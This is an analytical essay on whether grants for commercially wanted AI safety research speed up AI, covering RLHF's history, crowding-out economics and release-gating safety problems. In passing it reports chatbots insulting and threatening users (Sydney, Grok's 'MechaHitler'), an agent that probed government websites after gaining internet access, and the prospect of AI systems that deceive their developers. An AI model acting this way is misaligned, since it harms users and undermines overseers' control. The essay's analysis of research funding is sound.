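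Researchers elsewhere had many of the components. Ziegler and colleagues noted that another group had trained a summarising system on a reward learned from human evaluations at the same time. Others had used human ratings to improve translation and dialogue, and OpenAI's penalty for drifting too far from the original model came from earlier work on dialogue. The early team therefore probably had only a short head start on the basic idea, but it may have had a much longer one on a general-purpose assistant that could follow almost any instruction, since nobody unconnected with the team is known to have built such an assistant with RLHF before ChatGPT.

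### Ten billion dollars and a few weeks

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable, but the two were counting different things. Habryka was counting all company and government spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion for 2023. He thought $50–125 billion of that depended on how well AI products were doing, and he found it plausible that ChatGPT accounted for 8–20% of this part. Christiano was happy to accept $10 billion as an increase of 2–5% in that total.

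Another participant thought the total was too high and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023. Habryka had defended the $10 billion figure for ChatGPT's effect as a share of his own larger total, so the lower total wouldn't make that effect a fifth of all investment.

If AI progress were proportional to spending, an extra 2–5% for one year would produce between one and two and a half weeks of extra progress. Christiano expected less than a week from a one-year increase, since extra money has diminishing returns. Allowing for other effects, he thought ChatGPT's release would make advanced AI arrive one to four weeks sooner. Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI spending, and so count three to five times as much. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between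 companies much worse.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| How much of ChatGPT's effect was due to RLHF | Little, since imitation would have worked about as well | At least half |
| What this implies for RLHF | Days | At least 4–8 weeks |

The last row, which follows from the other two, shows that people disagree more about RLHF than about ChatGPT. Even Habryka's figure would overstate the effect of the *early* work if someone else would have developed RLHF a little later.

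GPT-4's release date provides another check on Habryka's figure of 16 weeks. Christiano thought that GPT-4 probably would have shown the public how good language models had become if ChatGPT hadn't. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT only made the public react 15 weeks sooner, it could have brought advanced AI forward by 15 weeks at most, and only if all later progress depended on that reaction. For Habryka's figure to be right, either the race must have caused a lasting increase in the speed of progress, or the public would have reacted later than March without ChatGPT. A later reaction is possible if there had been no RLHF at all, because OpenAI used it on GPT-4 too.

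### Two versions of GPT-3.5

Christiano's evidence that imitation works nearly as well as reinforcement learning came from two models that OpenAI sold to developers. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers written by people and any of its own answers that contractors had given the top score. It trained text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. In direct comparisons Christiano had seen, text-davinci-003 was only modestly better.

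The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models. The writer Gwern Branwen raised the more important objection that average scores on ordinary tasks tell us little about how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. That behavior is what worries a company about to launch a product. text-davinci-002 is also a doubtful example of what would have existed without research on human feedback, since its training relied on people rating the model's answers.

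Ouyang and colleagues compared RLHF with plain imitation of human-written answers. People preferred the RLHF model's answers 73% of the time, too often to say that imitation worked nearly as well.

In a 2024 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools. Schulman said that with access to GPT-3.5 they could have made something "decently close", but probably not with a single round of training on human-written answers. They would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, a process he called non-trivial and "a bit more like RL". So RLHF did have a substitute, but it was harder to use than Christiano's essay implies and closer to RLHF itself.

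Habryka had written that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but according to Schulman, ChatGPT was also built on a newer and stronger model. The chat format helped too, because contractors found it easier to judge what a helpful assistant should say than what makes a good completion of a text. But Schulman also said that OpenAI's main reinforcement learning project in 2022 was the work on following instructions, because customers were using those models. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that RLHF was unimportant to the business.

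### Sydney

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, was soon insulting and threatening people. Branwen guessed that it was an early GPT-4 that Microsoft had trained on sample conversations, without RLHF. Habryka saw this as close to an experiment, in which one company used RLHF and had a hit, while Microsoft used the next best method on a stronger model and got a product he called economically unviable.

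Microsoft confirmed in March that the chatbot used GPT-4, so Branwen was right about the model. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about launching it without more training. This fits Habryka's account but doesn't establish what kind of training was missing. The *New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had used RLHF on its version of GPT-4, but didn't make clear whether this was before or after the launch. A column in *Communications of the ACM* had suggested that Microsoft might have tried RLHF on the newer model and found it didn't work.

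Schulman's comments to Patel make that suggestion more plausible. OpenAI's first attempts at fine-tuning GPT-4 used its full system for training models to follow instructions, including reinforcement learning, and the results were still sometimes "pretty unhinged". Strange behaviour from an early GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that nobody had applied RLHF to it.

Sydney also differed from ChatGPT in ways that had nothing to do with RLHF. It could search the web, so it could read news stories about its own outbursts. One participant in the debate thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 did not. Haste was not the only problem, because Microsoft had some warning. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the chatbot had disturbed test users months before the launch. "Economically unviable"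 also proved too strong, because Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product going.

### What would John Schulman have done?

Christiano's best candidate for someone who would have developed RLHF anyway was Schulman, who specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Christiano thought Schulman would "pretty obviously" have done RLHF or something just as good. Habryka wasn't convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help commercialise AI. Habryka wanted evidence of RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced.

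Schulman's interview supports Christiano's account of the history. Schulman said that GPT-2 hadn't fully convinced him, and that after GPT-3 he and his team switched to seeing what they could do with language models. But by then Christiano's team at the same company had already shown that RLHF worked on language models. Given his interest in these models, Schulman would probably have trained them with some kind of reinforcement learning even without that work, but we can't tell from this how long he would have taken to think of using a reward model based on human preferences.

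Schulman's later career offers some evidence for each side. He left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and Stanford HAI's *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025) listed him as an Anthropic researcher. He then moved to the start-up Thinking Machines. In an interview summarised in daily.dev's *John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, he introduced its product Tinker, which lets other researchers fine-tune models without managing their own computers. Someone determined to avoid helping the industry would be unlikely to build it. Still, his choices after ChatGPT's success may not show what a warning could have persuaded him to do in 2020.

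### Would capabilities researchers have noticed?

Habryka recalled that, before ChatGPT, Christiano had doubted that RLHF could have a large commercial effect, because if it were a bottleneck, more people interested in capabilities would already have been working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. Whoever made the argument, it matters to funders because it would let them treat research as safe to fund when few people interested in capabilities are working on it.

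The argument that companies will do any profitable research themselves holds if they can see what an idea is worth and act on it quickly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had been public since 2017 and worked on language models by 2019, yet companies other than OpenAI mostly ignored it until ChatGPT made its value obvious.

Capabilities researchers had noticed the problem, though, and several groups were trying to make language models follow instructions by fine-tuning them on large collections of academic tasks. Ouyang and colleagues compared models trained on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, with their own model trained to imitate human-written answers. The FLAN model won 30% of its comparisons and the T0 model 27%, while the RLHF model won 73% against the same baseline. The test favoured OpenAI's methods because the prompts came mostly from its customers, who rarely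 want the kinds of task in the academic collections. Still, it seems that many researchers were working on the problem but few were working on the best solution. A funder who looked only at the problem would have concluded that companies were already dealing with it, and one who looked only at the method would have concluded that it had no commercial value.

Schulman has suggested that useful ideas can go unnoticed for even longer. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman thinks a few people with full hindsight could have built something at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If so, a field full of ambitious researchers missed a very valuable opportunity for three years or more.

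If no capabilities researchers are working on a method, that is some evidence that it wouldn't remove a commercial bottleneck. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that a method would remove one. If it would, there is a 30% chance that capabilities researchers would already be working on it, and if it wouldn't, a 5% chance. Finding that none are should then lower the funder's estimate from 50% to 42%. For the estimate to fall below 10%, the funder would have to believe that capabilities researchers are already working on about nine in ten of the methods that would remove a bottleneck.

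### After ChatGPT

Many more people began working on RLHF once it had proved its value. A history of reinforcement learning in the newsletter Interconnects describes how the field slowed down after the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s and revived after ChatGPT. *Post-training*, which covers everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text, became a main source of improvement. In 2024, Patel pointed out that the then-current GPT-4 scored about 100 points higher than the original on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. A lead of that size means winning about 64% of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training.

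Later in 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's reasoning team grew from about a dozen people to more than 300, according to the Latent Space podcast episode *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025).

This growth could mean that the early work had a larger effect than Christiano or Habryka estimated in 2023. Through RLHF, AI companies gained staff and software for applying reinforcement learning to language models, which may have helped them reach reasoning models sooner. But training for reasoning relies heavily on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so it doesn't need a model of human preferences. OpenAI also had a strong reinforcement learning group before it had RLHF. Nobody appears to have estimated how much of the later progress depended on the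 early work.

Companies have also taken over the question Christiano began with, how to learn more from less human feedback. It was neglected safety research in 2015 and had become ordinary product research about a decade later. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from a Google DeepMind team, reported a large improvement in the data efficiency of RLHF. Its method updates the reward model and the language model continually as people make their choices, whereas simpler versions collect all the choices first. One alignment researcher, who doubts that RLHF did much to commercialise AI, has said that a new paper making RLHF twice as data-efficient would be basically a capabilities paper.

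### How far one case can guide a funder

RLHF shows that safety research can have a large commercial effect that few people expect, including the researchers, but it can't show how often this happens. People argue about RLHF because it became famous, and nobody debates the many safety papers that no company used. If one project in a hundred brought advanced AI forward by eight weeks and the other 99 had no effect, the average would be just over half a day per project. A funder who treated RLHF as typical would overestimate the average harm a hundredfold. But a funder who looked at only a handful of projects would probably miss the harmful one and see no harm.

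The case is more informative about the funding rule, because we know roughly when companies wanted the work. In 2017, the method controlled simulated robots and had failed its first trial on language. A funder who avoided research that companies would pay for would have had no reason to reject it, and a grant could still have brought the work forward by years. By 2021, the same funder would have refused to support it, but OpenAI was by then paying to develop it for paying customers anyway.

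## What does a company do with the resources a grant saves it?

The head-start model leaves out the money that a grant saves a company. If the company spends that money on making its models more capable, the grant speeds up AI even if it doesn't make the research arrive any sooner. In that case, a funder can consistently object that the grant is both wasteful and harmful.

Economists call it *crowding out* when a company spends less of its own money on a kind of research because someone else has paid for it, and *crowding in* when the company spends more because someone else has paid for part of the work. The objection is serious only if crowding out is common and companies use the savings in ways that do real damage.

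### A model of what companies spend on safety

A contributor to an online forum raised this objection in 2026. In the contributor's model, safety research earns a company money by improving its brand and preventing accidents that would lead to lawsuits or regulation. The company spends more on safety until another dollar would earn just as much in capabilities. If an outside team then publishes research the company was about to pay for, the best remaining safety project is worth less to the company than another dollar spent on capabilities. The company therefore moves money out of safety until the returns are equal again.

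The contributor concludes that safety work of the kind companies want adds almost nothing to the total, whether a grant or a company pays for it. It also does slight harm, because the company probably spends most of its savings on developing AI faster. The model applies much less to work on catastrophic risks that does little for a company's business. The contributor doubts that funders have lost much by overlooking all this, since companies had little commercial interest in such risks until the Hugging Face incident. (Another argument in the post, that preventing small accidents may also prevent a useful public alarm, doesn't depend on this model.)

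A little algebra shows why the model predicts so much crowding out. Suppose a company divides a fixed sum between safety and capabilities. Let *q* be the share of a grant that pays for work the company would otherwise have bought. Let *u* be how fast the return on another dollar falls as the company spends more on safety, and *v* the same for capabilities. For a small grant:

fall in the company's own safety spending, per grant dollar = *q* × *u* ÷ (*u* + *v*)

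If a company already spends billions on capabilities, adding a few million more hardly changes the return from them. So *v* is close to zero, and the fall is close to *q*. If the company would certainly have bought all of the work without the grant, *q* is 1 and the grant adds nothing.

In an invented example, a foundation makes a $10 million grant, and 60% of it pays for work that one company would have bought. The company cuts its own safety spending by $6 million, so total safety spending rises by only $4 million. If 80% of the freed money goes to capabilities and the rest to things like marketing, capabilities spending rises by $4.8 million. The table applies the same 80% to other ways the company might respond.

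| Company's response to a $10 million grant | Change in total safety spending | Change in capabilities spending |
|---|---|---|
| Adds $5 million to its own safety spending | +$15 million | −$4 million |
| Changes nothing | +$10 million | 0 |
| Cuts its own safety spending by $6 million | +$4 million | +$4.8 million |
| Cuts its own safety spending by $10 million | 0 | +$8 million |

These sums are small for the AI industry. If progress were proportional to spending, adding $4.8 million to the lower guess for 2023 spending, $50 billion, would buy about 50 minutes of extra progress, and companies have spent far more since. The contributor also thinks the effect is unimportant now, because companies' safety budgets are so small, but that it could matter a bit more later.

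We can add the savings to the head-start model by letting *f* be the days of acceleration that the freed money buys:

value = *H* × (*s* − *X* × *a*) − *X* × *f*

Fifty minutes is about 0.035 days, so if *X* is 2, the freed money does as much harm as losing 0.07 units of safety progress. With the earlier values of 30 for *s* and 4 for *a*, each year of head start is worth 22 units, so this harm exceeds the benefit of the head start only if the head start is shorter than about a day. So a funder who worries about crowding out should worry mostly about the $6 million of safety work that the grant failed to add.

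The harm could be larger if many companies use the result. The contributor points out that public work can free money at every company that would have paid for it. Suppose five companies had each planned to spend $6 million on a private version of the same method. One $10 million grant would then free $30 million, and capabilities spending would rise by $24 million, enough for about four hours of progress. Total safety spending would fall by $20 million, but the loss to safety would be proportionally much smaller, because the five companies would each have paid for the same knowledge.

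The contributor adds that the harm depends on who saves the money. Someone who believes a company such as Anthropic mostly cares about the good of humanity, and pursues it sensibly, should count its savings as a benefit.

### Where the savings go

The 80% in the example is based on the assumption that a company has a fixed amount of money and would like to spend more on capabilities. That fits a start-up between funding rounds. A company that can easily raise money will already have funded every capabilities project that it expects to earn more than the cost of raising the money. Saving $6 million doesn't make the next project more profitable, so the company may borrow $6 million less or report a higher profit. The capabilities gain could then be close to zero even if crowding out is complete.

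The largest AI companies are probably nearer to this second case. They run short of computing power and skilled people, which money can't always buy quickly. A funder should therefore ask which resources a grant would save. If a safety experiment would have occupied thousands of chips for a month, the company can use those chips to train a new model instead. But if the experiment would have occupied four interpretability researchers, they will probably move to another interpretability project, because they know how to do that work and took the job to do it.

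Even resources that stay with the safety team can help capabilities. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, reportedly said that the company leans heavily towards safety work that also increases capabilities. If so, a safety team that a grant relieves of one task may take on another that increases capabilities more.

### Are researchers interchangeable?

In the model, a dollar of outside research replaces a dollar of the company's own. The contributor admits that this is too simple, because people who care about severe risks tend to do better safety work than people who only want good scores on a safety test. A company that relies on people who only want good scores might hide its problems instead of solving them, and end up with AI systems that deceive it. An outside team that replaces such work may improve safety a lot without increasing total spending. But company researchers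 usually have better access to the newest AI models, so the outside work can also be worse than the work it replaces.

Grants also compete with companies for staff, even when no company wants the results. A $10 million grant that pays for 20 experienced researchers adds much less safety than it appears to if they come from companies' safety teams, but it slows capabilities down if they come from capabilities teams. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety research has increasingly moved into AI companies, which makes funders who want experienced people more likely to take them from companies' safety teams. A grant that trains newcomers mostly avoids this problem but takes longer to produce anything.

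### Can a free result make a company spend more?

Safety research changes what other safety work is worth paying for, as Redwood Research's early work on control did. The model leaves this out because it assumes that a company has a fixed set of research to buy and that a grant only removes one item from it.

Suppose a company spends $4 million a year testing four models for dangerous abilities, at $1 million each. A grant then funds free software that cuts the cost of a test to $250,000. If the company now tests 20 versions of its models a year, it spends $5 million, so the grant has crowded in $1 million of company spending. If it tests only ten, it spends $2.5 million and saves $1.5 million, but it runs two and a half times as many tests as before. Safety can therefore improve a lot even when a grant crowds out company spending.

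When a result makes safety work cheaper, spending on that work rises only if the amount of work grows by a larger factor than its unit cost falls. This seems most likely for a method that opens up many new uses, and least likely for a finished product that a company needs only once, such as a filter for customers' addresses.

### Does a company have a safety budget?

A company might also have a fixed amount it is willing to give up for safety, in which case it would use any savings for more safety work. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this is a reasonable way to model companies. The budget in its model is how much usefulness a developer will sacrifice, which can mean delaying a release or accepting that safety measures will slow its work by 20%, as well as spending money. Outsiders can improve safety either by persuading the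 developer to sacrifice more or by inventing technology that gets more safety from the same sacrifice.

A fixed budget is most realistic when a company bargains with people who understand the risks. Valuable employees might threaten to quit unless the company makes concessions, and the company might agree to them up to a certain total cost. The employees would ask for whatever gives the most safety for that cost. If a grant pays for the first item on their list, they can ask for the next one instead, and all $6 million in the earlier example stays in safety.

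The concept stops being useful when a company is trying to satisfy people with other priorities or less knowledge, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. The company looks for the cheapest way to satisfy them, which may have little to do with reducing risk. A grant for a reassuring safety test could let such a company stop sooner. Redwood Research expects both situations to occur as AI becomes dangerous, and thinks the second may matter more.

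It also describes a developer who shares the funder's values but has a competitor close behind. Each further gain in capabilities is worth less to this developer than the last, so a bigger lead makes it willing to spend more on safety. Money that a grant frees for capabilities would therefore lead to some extra safety spending. Redwood Research expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances soon reach competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. A funder would also have to be very confident in the developer's values to rely on this effect.

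A company may change its safety budget even after announcing it. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to work on aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years, but the team it set up to lead this work didn't receive the promised share. A funder therefore shouldn't assume that savings will stay in safety just because a company says it has set resources aside.

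### What happens when governments pay for research

Nobody appears to have measured how grants change AI companies' safety spending. Economists have studied the question in other industries for decades, mainly by looking at government support for research and development (R&D).

The best-known evidence of crowding out comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which federal agencies set aside part of their research budgets for small firms. Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, studied firms in the programme in the early 1990s. Firms that already do a lot of research win more grants, so simply comparing winners with losers would have been misleading. Wallsten therefore used the size of the grant budgets at the agencies where a firm could apply, which should affect its chance of winning but not its interest in research.

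Wallsten estimated that each grant, worth about $500,000, reduced a firm's own R&D spending by about $530,000, which would mean complete crowding out. But he had R&D spending figures only for publicly traded firms, which gave 81 observations from a sample of 513 firms. The margin of error runs from about $80,000 to $980,000, or from a sixth of the grant to nearly twice it. The agencies with the largest budgets also deal with particular industries, whose firms may have been cutting research for other reasons.

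In *The R&D Boondoggle*, a magazine article about the study, Wallsten blamed the way agencies chose projects. Agencies had to judge proposals on technical merit and commercial potential, as a private investor would, so they probably chose many projects that investors or the firms themselves would have paid for. Officials pointed to products that reached the market as proof that the programme worked. A safety funder who measures success by how many companies adopt its grantees' methods could make the same mistake.

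In *Financing Innovation*, Howell (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion about the same programme at the Department of Energy. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win, so firms just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, apart from the grant. Comparing these firms, which economists call a *regression discontinuity design*, is close to running an experiment.

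The initial grants, of up to $150,000, raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, according to an earlier version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). In a report for the department, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), Howell used data on more than 4,500 firms and found that a grant increased a firm's patents by about 250%, when each patent is weighted by how often later patents cited it. A grant also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%.

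Howell didn't measure firms' own R&D spending, so these results don't directly contradict Wallsten's, but they show that the early grants enabled work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The follow-up grants of up to $1 million doubled citation-weighted patents, a far smaller effect per dollar than that of the early grants, and had no measurable effect on employment or revenue. Wallsten studied these larger follow-up grants, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

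### Why results differ by size and financing

A grant lets a young firm with a promising idea and no money do research it would otherwise have to put off. A firm with plenty of money will already have started on its best ideas, so a grant for one of them replaces money the firm would have spent anyway. Howell found that grants had larger effects on firms that had trouble raising money, and thinks they helped because they paid for prototypes. They are less likely to have worked mainly by reassuring investors about the firm.

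The pattern appears in other comparisons within the programme. Each previous grant cut the effect of a firm's next one on patents by about 20%. NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups* reports no measurable effect on firms working on conventional energy such as coal and natural gas, presumably because they could raise money elsewhere. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an overview for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell writes that grants seem to crowd out private investment among larger firms that win many of them. Wallsten's sample included many repeat winners, 61 of which had each received more than ten awards in three years.

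Studies of other countries give mixed results. Isabel Busom found complete crowding out in about 30% of a sample of Spanish firms. Marino, Lhuillery and colleagues found in *Additionality or crowding-out?* (2016) that subsidies to French firms either brought no extra private R&D or replaced some of it, with more crowding out at medium to high levels of subsidy. Aristei, Sterlacchini and Venturini found that subsidized manufacturers in the largest EU countries neither cut nor increased their own research spending in response to the subsidies from 2007 to 2009, during the financial crisis.

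Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined the results of many such studies, correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results and for differences between the studies. On average, they rejected crowding out but found no evidence that subsidies lead companies to add much money of their own. If that average held for AI safety, a $10 million grant would add roughly $10 million of research. But *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* notes that in reviews of the evidence, about 40–45% of estimates show either crowding out or no additional spending.

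### The case of defence research

The strongest evidence for crowding in comes from military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) used data on 26 industries in rich countries over 23 years, and separate data on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Simply comparing industries could mislead, because governments might give more research money to industries that are already growing, or to ones in trouble. To isolate the effect of public money, the study used changes in defence budgets caused by wars, elections and terrorist attacks. These changes have little to do with an industry's prospects, and industries such as aerospace always get a large share of the money.

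One study, published in 2025, found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D in an industry led to a 5–6% increase in privately funded R&D. At average levels of spending, each public dollar brought in about $6 of private R&D spending. For individual French firms, each public euro brought in only about €0.85. The industry figure may be higher because firms also get ideas from projects at other firms in their industry.

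The $6 figure needs care. Moretti and colleagues estimated a percentage effect, called an *elasticity*, and converted it into money like this:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

The $6 figure is the elasticity of 0.518 multiplied by the ratio of private to public spending, which implies that the ratio averaged almost 12. In the US aerospace industry, where the ratio was only about 1.2 in 2002, the same formula gives about $0.64 per public dollar. A funder can't sensibly apply the formula to AI. If companies spent $50 billion on AI research and philanthropists spent $100 million, it would imply that each grant dollar brings in $259 of company money.

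Moretti and colleagues suggest three reasons for crowding in. A government contract may pay for a laboratory that the firm can then use for its own projects, publicly funded discoveries may help other firms, or the money may reach firms that can't borrow. The last reason fits Howell's findings, but the French data don't clearly support it. Small firms seemed to add less of their own money than large ones, though the estimates were too imprecise to be sure. So even a rich company can respond to public money by spending more, if the money makes the company's own projects more worthwhile.

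### Grants to outsiders

Large AI companies resemble the established firms, whose own research spending was crowded out by grants, more than they resemble the energy start-ups. If a philanthropist paid one of them to do safety research it already wanted to do, the grant would probably crowd out the company's own spending. But the firms in the studies above received the money themselves, while safety funders mostly pay universities and nonprofits. An AI company gets published research from these grants, which may or may not replace something it was going to pay for.

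The closest comparison is with medical research. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied how grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which go mainly to outside researchers, affect drug and biotechnology companies. The NIH's institutes rank applications by score and fund them in order until the money runs out. By luck, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff than others, and so receive more money than expected. Azoulay and colleagues used these windfalls to study the effect of public money on the companies.

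An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. That figure counts company patents in related areas whether or not they cite the funded research, so it accounts for crowding out. Half of the additional patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for. In *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?*, Ouellette (2018) considers the lack of measurable crowding out one of the study's firmer results, and its estimates of the patents' value much less certain.

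When public research identifies the gene that causes a disease, drug companies have a reason to spend more. Someone still has to find a compound and test it on patients, and a patent can make that profitable. A basic discovery about how language models represent their goals might encourage company research in the same way, though the incentive would be weaker without patents. A finished jailbreak detector leaves a company with little to add, so it is more likely to replace the company's own work.

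Outside research may also have little effect on company spending in either direction. Moretti and colleagues included public R&D at universities and government laboratories in one analysis and found that it had no significant effect on private R&D. They added it mainly to check their other results, so this isn't a strong test. But if the finding held for AI safety, a $10 million grant to a university would neither free much company money nor prompt companies to spend much more.

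Howell and four colleagues studied cuts in federal funding at 22 US universities. Researchers who lost funding were about twice as likely to become inventors on a patent, but they published less, especially basic research, and were about half as likely to found a high-tech start-up. This was partly because private funders replaced federal ones and used contracts to keep control of the results. If a safety funder withdraws because a company is willing to pay, the work may continue, but other developers might never see it.

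Safety funders could get better evidence from their own rejected applications. Wallsten proposed that agencies follow the projects that narrowly missed funding and see how many found private money. A safety funder could check two years after each near miss whether any AI company had done the work. If companies had done most of these projects, similar grants probably crowded out company spending, or at least only got the work done a little sooner. A single foundation might need several years to collect enough cases, but funders that pooled their records could find out much faster.

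## Can solving the problems companies want solved increase risk?

Besides speeding up the development of more capable AI systems, a grant could do harm by leading a company to release an existing model sooner. Suppose a company won't release a powerful model it has finished because the model sometimes deletes customers' files. A funded team that fixes this fault teaches the company nothing about building more capable models, but it removes the company's reason for waiting. If the model has a second fault that nobody has noticed, the public will encounter it sooner.

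A simple rule describes when such a company releases a model:

release date = the later of (the date the model is ready) and (the date the company fixes the last problem it insists on fixing)

Suppose a model will be ready in 6 months, but the company insists on first fixing three problems that will take 4, 9 and 14 months, so it will release the model in month 14. A grant that cuts the longest job from 14 months to 8 would bring the release forward to month 9. Speeding up the nine-month job instead would not change the release date. Now suppose outside researchers need 12 months to find and fix a danger the company doesn't know about. They would finish two months before the release without the grant, but three months after it with the grant.

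The head start also limits this harm, since a fix that arrives six months early can bring the release forward by at most six months.

### Problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, generalized this worry. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and government officials can see and understand it, so that they probably won't release an AI, or allow its release, while the problem seems unsolved. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so that they may well release the AI or allow its release anyway. Dai says there are many degrees in between. We can call the two kinds visible and hidden.

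Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems has low or even negative value for someone mainly concerned about human extinction or a similar catastrophe, because it brings forward the release of very powerful AI and leaves less time for the hidden problems. Work on hidden problems doesn't have this drawback. He thinks it is best to make hidden problems visible, because leaders will then wait for a solution. Solving a problem that nobody recognises is less useful, since the solution will probably never get into a product.

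Dai's examples of problems visible to most AI companies include a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity and a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons. At first he gave no examples of hidden problems, because readers who can't see a problem tend to dismiss it as unreal. His later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), includes the risk that advanced AI will concentrate wealth and power by making very large organisations more efficient. Another item is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy before people can safely rely on them for safety research.

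Dai's argument gives funders a reason to avoid research that companies want, even if the research neither advances capabilities nor wastes money. Commercial demand may be a better guide to the risk Dai describes than to capability effects, since a company will pay a lot for a fix that gets a finished product onto the market.

Even a fix that makes a model much safer can increase the total risk. One forum author pointed out that a company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than society should. Suppose a company releases any model that it thinks has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. It won't release a model with a 3% chance. If safety research cuts the chance to 0.8%, the company releases the model, and the world faces a 0.8% risk instead of almost none. Further research that cuts the risk from 0.8% to 0.1% makes the world safer. Safety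 research increases the total risk only if it brings a model below the company's threshold and the company wouldn't soon have got there without help.

### Would companies really wait?

Dai's argument depends on leaders holding back a model with visible problems. Someone replying to Dai called this "the halt assumption" and doubted it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader thought companies would release a model even after someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic problems, because their competitors would otherwise get ahead.

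These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because the stakes were low. As one participant said, companies may release today's faulty models because the models aren't very dangerous yet. We can't infer from this what they would do with a model that might kill millions of people.

Dai responded by narrowing the argument to problems that are "actually likely to gate deployment". This saves the argument but makes it apply to much less research, because companies may want many kinds of safety work without being willing to delay deployment for them. For example, Dai had been uneasy about a philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A critic replied that Carlsmith would be working on the company's model specification, a document that describes how its models should behave, and that Anthropic would hardly delay a model because its specification was mediocre. The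 critic concluded that without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse specification.

### What held models back in 2026

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out releasing a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. But the company's leaders can overrule the internal group that recommends safeguards.

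Astra was the first model to test the stricter part of this policy. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. The company slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

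On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. The same day, the company said it would release Astra soon and at first limit its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is close to what Dai describes, in that leaders saw a problem, waited for safeguards and then went ahead.

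However, only 25 days passed between the announcements of the slowdown and the coming release. If a grant had given OpenAI all the safeguards in July, it might have brought Astra's release forward by about a month. A typical grant would have supplied a small part of the safeguards and saved much less time, or none if OpenAI was still waiting for the rest.

OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This was its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the safeguards it now uses from training to release. During the pause, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), which argues that developers should have to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement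 learning runs before continuing them. If companies adopt this policy, safety problems will hold back training as well as release. A method that makes the documentation quicker to produce could then lead to more capable models sooner, even though the method itself doesn't improve a model.

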